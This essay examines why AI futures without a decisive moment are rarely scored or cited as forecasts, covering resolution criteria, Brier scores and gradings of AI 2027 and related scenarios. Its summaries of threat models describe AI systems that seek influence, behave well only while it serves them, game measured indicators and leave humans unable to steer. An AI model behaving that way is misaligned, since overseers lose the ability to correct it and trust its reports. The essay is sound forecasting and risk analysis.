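# Why AI futures without a decisive moment are rarely scored, cited or treated as forecasts

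## What a climax-free AI future is, and what scoring one would mean

Researchers, forecasters and writers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often present their expectations as accounts of how the coming years or decades could go. Some accounts are stories with dated chapters and invented companies, and others are essays about markets, institutions and how fast people adopt new technology. Catastrophe is a common theme, including takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans relatively quickly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that discussion of AI risk concentrates on deliberate misuse and on AI systems that act abruptly, against their makers' intentions, to gain a decisive advantage.

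In other accounts, companies, governments and many AI systems change over years, and the world ends up very different without any single moment deciding the outcome. These accounts may get less attention as predictions than they deserve, or the lack of attention may be reasonable because nobody could check them against events. To tell which, one needs to know what such an account claims and what it would take to mark it right or wrong.

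### Climax and climax-free

From here on, a climax is a single event or decision in a story of the future that settles who or what controls the outcome. A climax-free future is an account of a future with advanced AI that contains no such event or decision. The future it describes may be good, bad or mixed, and events in it may move quickly.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shows how bad and how fast a climax-free future can be. Its central story is about a "production web", a network of companies that automate under competitive pressure until they trade mainly with one another and humans can no longer steer them. In the slow versions, software and robots replace human workers over a few years. In the fast version, which begins with the release of bargaining software, factories are multiplying themselves by early in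 the second year. The versions also differ in which jobs go first and how the banks respond, but in all of them humanity dies out without any particular company's move deciding the outcome.

In each version, people collectively realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. The realisation comes too late to be a climax, because by then the companies' facilities are too well defended and too involved in meeting basic human needs for anyone to stop them. Critch's essay also includes a "flash war", in which one country's attack-detection system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Critch would put much of the blame on the background habit of deterring threats with threats, but this story still has a climax because its outcome depends on one event.

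### The accounts in question

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the oldest of the main texts. Its Part I describes a society that uses machine learning to pursue whatever it can easily measure, such as profit or reported crime, and in which humans slowly lose influence. Christiano describes human control over the levers of power as weakening by degrees, which rules out a decisive event. He also writes that there may be no discrete point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, though that alone would not rule out a decisive event, since one could go unrecognised.

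Part II of the same post is a borderline case. Some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that serves their interests. Society comes to depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. The climax comes when a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster starts a cascade of failures, after which there is no chance to correct course. But Christiano adds that humanity could meet a similar fate without any overt catastrophe, for instance if military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. In this variant, as in the production web, people discover a loss that has already happened. A later writer who refers to "What failure looks like" as a whole could therefore mean either kind of future, and only Part I is a clear example of a climax-free one.

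*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form, in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They expect the loss to become effectively irreversible, which implies a point of no return, but no event would mark when society crosses it.

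The fourth text, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is much less bleak. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the technology improves. The word "normal" has misled some readers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they do not mean mundane or predictable, and that the social effects of powerful technologies regularly surprise everyone.

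By contrast, *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, branches in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. Each of the two choices leads to a different ending.

### Scenario and forecast

A scenario is a connected description of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about the future whose author states or implies how likely it is. One document can contain both, as *AI 2027* does. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal and also calls its story one of many possible futures. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast", meaning the future that seemed most likely to him and his co-authors, though the real one would probably differ in many ways.

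Those statements are consistent. Suppose a story has ten steps, and its author correctly gives each step an 80% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even though the author judged every step correctly, they should expect the whole story to fail about nine times in ten. It may still be more likely than any other story told in the same detail. Lifland gave a real example on *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. The team had to pick specific goals for its fictional AI systems, and he recalled that it gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

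So it makes little sense to mark a whole scenario right or wrong, and scorers have to judge its individual claims instead. The same applies to climax-free accounts, and Christiano says of his own subject that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Critch's method suggests a way round this. The versions of the production web differ in detail but share a trend towards more automation and less human control. The trend must be at least as probable as any single version, since it comes true if any of them does. An author could therefore forecast the trend and leave the details open, but "less human control" is much harder to check than a statement about which jobs go first.

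Scoring a forecast also requires knowing whether its "likely" date is a mode, the single most probable value, or a median, the value with half of the probability on either side. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be years apart when an event could come soon or take a very long time, and a reader who confuses them will score the wrong claim.

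Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome as they see it and have not tried to quantify probabilities. From this, a reader can infer that they think a more dramatic future and a less dramatic one about equally likely, but not how likely they think a loss of human control is. They also offer their essay as a description of present AI and as a prescription for how to treat it, and nobody can score a prescription. Some developments would still count against them. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with the *AI 2027* team, they accept that things would not be normal at all if "strong AGI", a system at least as good as top humans at learning, adapting and working reliably, were in use within a decade, though they do not expect this.

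### Resolution criteria

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to write resolution criteria, which state what observation, by what date, would make the forecast count as right or wrong.

Sometimes a few lines of definitions would be enough to make a prediction scorable. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, the fictional leading AI company, has revenue of $35 billion in 2026. A scorer would have to decide which real company stands in for OpenBrain, whether the figure means money received during the year or the annual rate reached by December, and whose published accounts to use.

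Scoring the claim that humans will have less influence over the economy requires an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. One candidate is the share of national income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% in the United States for over a century and which, in their account, tends toward zero. The rule might be that the forecast is right if labour's share of US GDP for 2035, as first published by a named statistical office, is below 50%. That is clear enough to settle an argument, but the share could fall because human shareholders had grown richer, with human control intact. The indicator could also miss a real loss of influence, since in Christiano's Part I the official figures look good because powerful systems are working to make them look good.

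Accounts with a climax have similar difficulties. *AI 2027* dates its "superhuman coder" to March 2027 and defines it as a system that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Even with a precise month, a scorer would have to decide which tests such a system must pass. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. To keep the outcome unambiguous, the question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so diluted that we learn little from the answer about AI's effects on the world. In their later guide, they argue that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact.

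A good rule therefore has to meet two competing demands. Strangers must be able to apply it and agree on the answer, and the answer must still bear on what people cared about when they asked. Climax-free futures seem to be at a disadvantage on the second. Dates and named events at least give a scorer somewhere to start.

### The Brier score

Scoring means comparing a forecast with what happened, by a number or an explicit grade. For yes-or-no events the usual number is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the forecast as a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one event is then

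(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event did not happen, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying either 90% or 50% gives a worse expected score of 0.25. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event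 itself, so skill can't remove it.

Scorers can learn little about a forecaster's skill from one event, because even events given a well-calibrated 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. They therefore average over many events, so they need many claims that come with probabilities and whose dates have passed. If an author gave no probabilities, a reader can still grade the claims as right, partly right or wrong. The reader could also supply the probabilities, but the score would then measure the reader's judgement instead of the author's.

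### Three kinds of neglect

An account may be called neglected because nobody has ever scored it, because other writers never cite it, or because they cite it only for its reasoning about causes and never as a forecast, a claim about what will happen that could turn out wrong. People who complain of neglect do not always say which they mean, and each complaint needs different evidence. A published grade would disprove the claim that nobody has scored the account, and a reference list that includes it would disprove the claim that nobody cites it. Checking whether anyone has cited it as a forecast requires reading the citing sentences to see how each author used it.

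*What failure looks like* and *AI as Normal Technology* are both well known. Dozens of later forum posts link to the first, including literature reviews and a survey on AI risk scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor say the second quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

Citation as an argument is also easy to find. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 work to support the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely. A reader can accept that reasoning without having a view on whether Christiano's future will happen. To cite him as a forecaster, they would have had to attach a probability or a date to his future, or ask how closely events since 2019 had matched it.

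A lack of scores is harder to interpret than a lack of citations. An account of a climax-free future may go unscored because it has no dates or probabilities, which its author could have fixed. The events it describes may be too diffuse or too far off for anyone to predict with skill, in which case better presentation would not help. Or the account may contain checkable claims that the AI risk community, meaning the researchers, forecasters, funders and forum writers who work on catastrophic risks from AI, has not looked for.

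## Which AI futures have been scored and cited

Accounts of the future may go unscored because they have no climax, or simply because they have no dates to check. One way to tell is to sort the best-known accounts by both features and see which ones people have graded.

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both have dates and a climax. *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China whose winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Two other accounts have dates but no climax. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post from August 2021, is a story with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is a similar story covering a longer period.

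Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the standard example of an undated account with a climax. Bostrom argues that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain enough of an advantage to control the world, but he doesn't say when. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Part I of *What failure looks like* have neither dates nor a climax. *AI as Normal Technology* belongs with them, since Narayanan and Kapoor commit only to a timescale of decades.

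| | One event decides the outcome | No event decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Dated** | *AI 2027*: its authors graded it in February and August 2026. *Situational Awareness*: at least three outside reviewers graded it in 2025 and 2026 | *What 2026 looks like*: an outside reviewer graded it in 2025, and its author reviewed it in an interview in 2026. *A History of the Future*: no known grading |
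| **Undated** | *Superintelligence*: no known grading | *What failure looks like* (Part I), *Gradual Disempowerment*, *AI as Normal Technology*: no known grading |

In this small sample, an account needs dates to get a score but doesn't need a climax. *What 2026 looks like* is weak evidence that a climax is unnecessary, because the story stops in 2026 and may lack one only because it ends early. Laine's story continues to a changed world without a climax, and it seems to have no score. The details of the gradings also show which parts of each account people have tested.

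### The first grading of *AI 2027*

On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published a grading of its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the chapters about 2025 with what had happened. For numerical claims, it estimated a pace of progress instead of marking each claim right or wrong. A pace of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

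OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI therefore took about six months to make a gain that takes about two in the story, which is roughly a third of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe valuation as well behind pace.

They graded 15 numerical claims this way. Some were about money or computing power. Others used SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether an AI system can fix real faults in public software, or the coding "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The team also estimated "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the AI companies' own software research.

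| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% coding time horizon | The team's central trajectory | 1.04 times the pace |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing substantially larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

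The headline result was that the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though this figure depends a good deal on how the claims are averaged. Seven of the 15 claims concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less central than what AI systems can do. They therefore averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 claims directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figures is sensible, but someone who cared more about computing power could defend the higher ones.

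The time horizon result has a different problem, which is that the graph the team originally published contained an error. Measured against the curve on that graph, progress was at 0.66 of the predicted pace. The 1.04 in the table comes from comparing progress with a trajectory from the model behind the graph. So whether METR's measurements were on schedule depends on whether the forecast was the published graph or the model it was meant to show.

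Uplift scored badly mostly because the AI Futures Project revised its starting estimate, rather than because of events in 2025. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the year. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its old estimate for the beginning, which looks like almost no progress. Replying to a reader, the project conceded that the level of uplift was very uncertain and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

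Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the story's unquantified sentences. They judged most of these on pace, including the claim that AI assistants able to use a computer would exist but struggle to find users. They were wrong about the leading company's lead, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at zero to two. They admitted that a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was easy to get right, because it was already true when they published it. They did not decide whether the story was right that 2025 would have no more incidents as extreme as those of earlier years, except ones that users provoked. That summer xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own.

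Without resolution criteria, sympathetic and unsympathetic readers can grade such sentences differently. One reader commenting on the grading pointed out that the story describes models as "frequently" updated without specifying how often. The reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave the prediction a B or B-minus, whereas the authors had simply agreed with their own prediction.

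### The regrading, and the part nobody has tested

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead estimated in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% when they needed a single number. The rise from the earlier 65% does not show that AI progress sped up, because the team had also changed how it did the evaluation. It had dropped old claims, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been one of the worst results, and had started to estimate uplift separately for public and internal AI systems.

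In the new grading, the least accurate prediction in *AI 2027* was about how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The team had chosen a survey to measure this, and the survey showed no change. The team still believes that AI has become much more prominent over the past year, and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. That may be right, but it is hard to hold forecasters to their predictions if they question the measure only after it goes against them. Accounts of gradual social change consist largely of claims like this one, so people scoring them would face the problem far more often.

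The longer passages also had mixed results. The team considers the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring computing power. As far as the team could tell, this had not happened. The chapter's estimate that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months was more accurate, since the gap is about four months on one index of AI capabilities.

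All of these claims belong to the build-up. *AI 2027* splits into two endings at a committee's decision in October 2027, more than a year after the latest events that anyone has graded. Measuring the pace of events also cannot show that the story is heading towards the wrong ending. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track and, if they are, shifting the remaining dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for example, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The calculation estimates when the world would reach the climax, assuming the rest of the story is right.

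Growing revenue and better coding agents would fit many other futures, including ones without a decisive moment. In a forecast included in *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of claims about AI, Matthew Barnett thinks that *AI 2027* will look about right "based on vibes" until around 2029. But he does not expect US economic growth to pass 15% in any year up to then, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. If he is right, *AI 2027* could keep scoring well for two more years and still be wrong about the events that made it famous.

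So far, the team has graded the part of *AI 2027* that covers 2025 and the first half of 2026, which describes competing companies, better products and a government that is slow to react. Read on its own, this part is close to a story without a decisive moment. The grading is evidence that people can score such stories when they include dates and numbers.

### *What 2026 looks like* and its reviewers

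Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He began with the situation in 2021, wrote his best guess about the next year, and continued from that guess to the year after. He used the same method for *AI 2027*.

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Its author, who had no part in the original story, extracted 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and scored each 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 for right.

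| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some decline is natural in a story where each year builds on guesses about the year before.

A count of correct predictions means little if they were easy, so the reviewer also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gave an average of 3.37 out of 10. The reviewer took this scale from a report by the research group Arb on earlier futurists, in which Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50. As the reviewer says, the comparison is unfair to Asimov, whose predictions were for 36 years ahead on average. All of the claims that turned out wrong had a difficulty of at least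 3, so Kokotajlo's errors were among his more speculative predictions.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The reviewer spent about an hour grading, mostly by intuition with a few quick searches. The published average for correctness is 1.43, but the counts in the table give 1.34. The reviewer also changed several correctness scores after showing them to Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check all of the scores or endorse them.

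A second review shows that judgements of the same prediction can vary. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the old story for Asterisk. Both reviews discuss his prediction that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 reviewer lists it among the most impressive in the story. Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. The story doesn't define "substantially", so each reviewer had to decide what it meant.

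The reviewers agree on most points. Kokotajlo correctly expected large training costs and enough revenue to recover them. He described AI systems that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of these systems, which he called "bureaucracies", that check one another's work. Companies now sell both, the second as "agents". He expected AI assistants to finally become useful in 2026, and he and Collier think they have.

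The failures in *What 2026 looks like* include the timing of American restrictions on chip exports to China, which it places in mid-2024. *Introducing AI 2027*, an admiring post by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, notes that they came in late 2022. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but that year most of the factories were running late and the shortage was getting worse. His most elaborate mistake was to predict that AI would make propaganda so effective that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West would use separate sets of technology. He told Collier that he had basically missed this one.

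He correctly predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in 2025, but he was wrong about how companies would build them. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. AI became good at Diplomacy in 2022, but the agents of 2025 were trained on mathematics, programming and web research. He therefore earns full marks for predicting the agents' arrival but very few for predicting how companies would build them. The same difference in scores could arise with any account that people value for its explanation of causes.

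The 2025 reviewer had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on broad effects on society. If that is right, it is a bad sign for accounts without a decisive moment, which are mostly about society. But the impression came from skimming a list of 35 claims, and in the interview Kokotajlo argues that he underestimated the spread of AI. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he puts the true figure in the billions. He also predicted that AI would have no effect on economic growth by 2026.

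Even the propaganda prediction did not clearly fail. Kokotajlo told Collier that the effect could be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising it, or so small as to be negligible. The people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, and the platforms do not share their data. A hidden influence on millions of conversations is close to what Christiano and Kulveit's group worry about, and Kokotajlo, who tried in good faith to grade his prediction of one five years later, could not be sure whether he had been right.

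Collier asked how much this record should make her trust *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered that it should count for something but not everything. The newer story looks fewer years ahead but includes more changes in technology, ending with AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. His successes between 2022 and 2026 don't test his ability to predict that kind of self-improvement.

### A dated future with no known score

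Laine's story has as many dates as Kokotajlo's and continues well past the point where most authors put their climax. Laine published *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* in three parts on his blog, then posted it on the forum LessWrong on 17 February 2025, about six weeks before *AI 2027* came out. He says the story is deliberately extremely specific and that he prefers concrete guesses to abstract descriptions of trends.

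In Laine's story, AI makes software almost free to produce in 2026 and 2027, and the software industry collapses into many tiny competing products. In 2028 Anthropic builds AI systems that are superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research. They are a mild disappointment, because AI research still depends on expensive experiments and the systems have no special talent for choosing which ones to run. Many other accounts would treat their arrival as the decisive moment. White-collar work disappears over the following years as competing companies and governments adopt AI. Robots follow, with 40 million humanoid robots shipped in 2033, and American politicians respond with a law that lets ordinary citizens own local robot businesses.

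The scenario is very nearly a dated account of gradual disempowerment. It comes closest to a climax in 2037, when the United States and China fire weapons at each other's automated factories on Mars. While the weapons are still on their way, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries. The agreement does not settle whether people control either country, and they are already losing that control. By 2040 people still own and govern things on paper, but they make almost no meaningful decisions about where the world is going. They see their wealth rising and no longer understand the systems that produce it.

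Readers on LessWrong did treat the story as a prediction. One praised Laine for avoiding the usual "one model to rule them all" and describing many powerful actors who compete and cooperate. Another objected that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030, and thought that an economy of self-reproducing robots could grow as fast as grass within a year or two of superintelligence. Laine answered that AI progress in the story never slows, but people stop noticing it because intelligence is no longer what holds the economy back. Their disagreement depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Nobody appears to have since compared the story with events, though an informal grading in a comment thread could easily escape notice.

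Many of Laine's claims could be graded by the autumn of 2026. In Laine's scenario, AI systems in 2025 can operate a computer somewhat unreliably and never authorise a payment without asking a human. *AI 2027* describes assistants that ask users to confirm purchases, and Lifland and Kokotajlo marked that passage correct. Much of the same evidence could therefore be used to grade Laine's claim. Other claims in the scenario are due by the end of 2026, including that Singapore and Estonia will have tried out medical appointments with AI doctors on a significant scale, and that Australia and Canada will have banned under-16s from talking to most AI systems that have voices or human-like avatars.

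One of Laine's numbers can already be checked. In his story, AI makes Anthropic's staff 1.6 times as productive by the middle of 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains several estimates to compare this with, though they measure coding speed rather than general productivity. Anthropic's own staff survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of about 4 times. A METR study of other programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2 times. Laine's figure is therefore far too low compared with Anthropic's survey, somewhat too low compared with Kokotajlo's estimate, and too high compared with METR's result. The *AI 2027* team had similarly conflicting evidence and still published a grade.

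The later chapters also contain numbers. World manufacturing output in 2040 is more than a thousand times its 2025 level, and governments are barely willing to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. The second figure could serve as an indicator of lost influence, but someone would first have to define a government's resources. Laine attaches no probabilities to his claims, but Kokotajlo attached none to most of his in 2021, and reviewers still graded them.

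### Why some dated accounts get graded

Including dates in a scenario does not guarantee that anyone will score it. Part of the difference between Laine's story and *AI 2027* is that Kokotajlo's team grades its own work. The team says it filled the scenario with falsifiable predictions for this purpose, and it uses the results in its forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. Laine had no organisation behind him and no forecasting model to update.

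Outsiders need a reason to grade someone else's forecast, and one reason is that it is famous. Aschenbrenner's essay has attracted more outside graders than any other account here. Harris (2026) explains in *How did Leo do* that he checked the essay because it had influenced many people's thinking, including his own. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) followed a few months later and mentions a third evaluation, by Nathan Delisle in June 2025. The scorecard rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which the graders of Kokotajlo's stories did not do.

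The amount of work involved is a poor reason to leave other texts ungraded. Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check each of the essay's main claims against the evidence as of March 2026. A year earlier, the reviewer of *What 2026 looks like* had tried something similar with OpenAI's o3-mini, without web search. The model was fairly good at finding predictions but poor at judging them, and its scores differed from the reviewer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. A rough first grading now takes an evening's work, even for a story without a decisive moment.

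An account's fame could depend on having a climax, so accounts without one might go unscored partly because fewer people read them. The comparison cannot establish this because only three of these texts have scores, Kokotajlo was the lead author on two of them, and Lifland helped grade those two. One careful review of Laine's story would fill the most important gap in the table.

### Citation, and citation as a forecast

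The undated accounts without a decisive moment have no scores, but academic readers have not ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues published a version of *Gradual Disempowerment* in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field. It was a position paper, a category for arguments about what researchers should believe or do. The abstract contains no date or probability, only the claim that the loss "could" happen, so the paper offers little to cite as a forecast.

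Citation counts would be a poor way to compare these accounts, because scholarly indexes unevenly cover websites like *AI 2027* and forum posts like Christiano's and Laine's. Counts also don't show whether a text was cited as an argument or as a forecast. A collection of predictions avoids that problem because everything in it is included as a forecast.

Taylor compiles a list of AI predictions every year. The 2025 edition has about 85 entries from researchers, executives and online commentators, arranged by the year each prediction is for. *AI 2027* has an entry for its forecast of a superhuman coder, and three other people, including Barnett, state their predictions relative to *AI 2027*. Laine, Christiano's post and *Gradual Disempowerment* do not appear. The only entry from a text without a decisive moment is the expectation in *AI as Normal Technology* that the large effects of AI will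 take decades.

Taylor files that entry under 2035. If AI has transformed the economy by then, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. If it has not, that won't show they were right, because many people who expected the transformation in 2040 may also be right.

Some people who have described AI futures without a decisive moment are in the collection for other predictions. Critch, who wrote the story of the production web, is listed as giving a 75% probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2028. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is listed as predicting that "real AI" is about five years away and will probably lead to human extinction within a few years of its development. Readers of the collection would see both men's forecasts of when a technology will arrive, but would not learn that either had described a slow loss of control.

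Taylor's collection includes predictions of gradual change. In one entry, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, the share of work hours assisted by AI rises from 2% to 18% by 2030. Guive Assadi gives less than a 30% chance that American unemployment will stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. Both predictions have a number and a deadline without involving a decisive event, and Taylor prefers specific claims about the near term because they are quicker to evaluate. Taylor also calls the collection a convenience sample, so the absence of any particular text could be an accident.

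## Missing dates and probabilities

To score a prediction, a reader needs a claim, a date by which it should come true, a probability, and a source of evidence that will show whether it did. *What failure looks like* and the other undated accounts usually supply only the claim, often in words that nobody could check. Readers can add the missing parts, but the forecast then becomes partly their own.

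### Turning a sentence into a question

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects police to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. He writes that "eventually this will be driven by creating a false sense of security", and that the police will hide their failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens.

If he is right, official crime figures should improve without people becoming any safer. The United States has two sources that could test this. The FBI collects figures on the crimes that police record. The Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which interviewers ask a large sample of people what crimes they have suffered, including crimes they never reported. A scorer could ask whether the rate of violent crime recorded by US police will be at least 30% lower in 2040 than in 2025, while the rate in the survey is no lower.

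| What a scorer needs | In Christiano's post | In the question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Police create a false sense of security | Recorded violent crime falls by 30% or more and surveyed violent crime does not fall |
| Place | None | United States |
| Date | "Eventually" | 2040, compared with 2025 |
| Probability | None | Still missing |
| Source | None | FBI and Bureau of Justice Statistics |

Christiano did not commit to anything in the last column. If the answer in 2040 is no, he could fairly reply that he never mentioned 2040, the United States or violent crime. He also expects people to overcome such problems "for a while" by noticing them and improving the measures, but he does not say for how long, so accurate police figures in 2040 would be compatible with his account. A yes would not prove him right either, since victims might have stopped calling the police for reasons unrelated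 to AI.

The post is also conditional. Christiano presents these as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if nobody works out how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. A scorer would need a way to tell whether that condition had been met.

Christiano does give one rough probability. He thinks failure will "probably not" look like the popular image of a powerful AI system suddenly overcoming humanity, which implies that he gives that scenario less than half the probability among futures that go badly. But this leaves open how likely failure is, and how he would divide the rest between the slow decline of Part I and the cascade of breakdowns in Part II.

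### The arithmetic of a missing date

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of ever coming true and assumes that, if it does, it is equally likely to do so at any time from 2030 to 2060. If it hasn't come true by 2036, the reader should rule out the first six of those thirty years, which removes a fifth of the 50 percentage points, or 10. That leaves 40 points for the claim coming true later and 50 for it never coming true. The reader's new probability is 40 / (40 + 50), or about 44%.

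In general, if the reader starts with belief *p* and a fraction *f* of the period has passed without result, the new belief is

*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*)

| If nothing has happened by | Fraction of the period gone | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 50% |
| 2036 | 1/5 | 44% |
| 2045 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 2055 | 5/6 | 14% |
| 2060 | 1 | 0 |

If the author had instead given a 50% chance that the claim would come true by 2036, a scorer could grade the forecast that year, whatever the outcome.

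When the author gives no date, readers have to choose the period. Someone who spreads the same 50% over the three centuries after 2030 would still give the claim about a 49.5% chance in 2036. Someone with no period in mind has no reason to change their belief merely because time has passed. All these readers are reasoning correctly, and nothing in the text shows which period is right. Other evidence, such as a discovery about how AI systems pursue measurable goals, could still change their beliefs.

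Missing dates also make it easy to count successes and ignore failures. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu complains that many futurists make vague predictions and then take credit for anything that resembles them. One of his main targets, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did give dates. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, human life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029. Luu could point out that the date had slipped by more than a year per year, which people might not have noticed if Kurzweil had written "eventually".

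### *The Age of Em* and its condition

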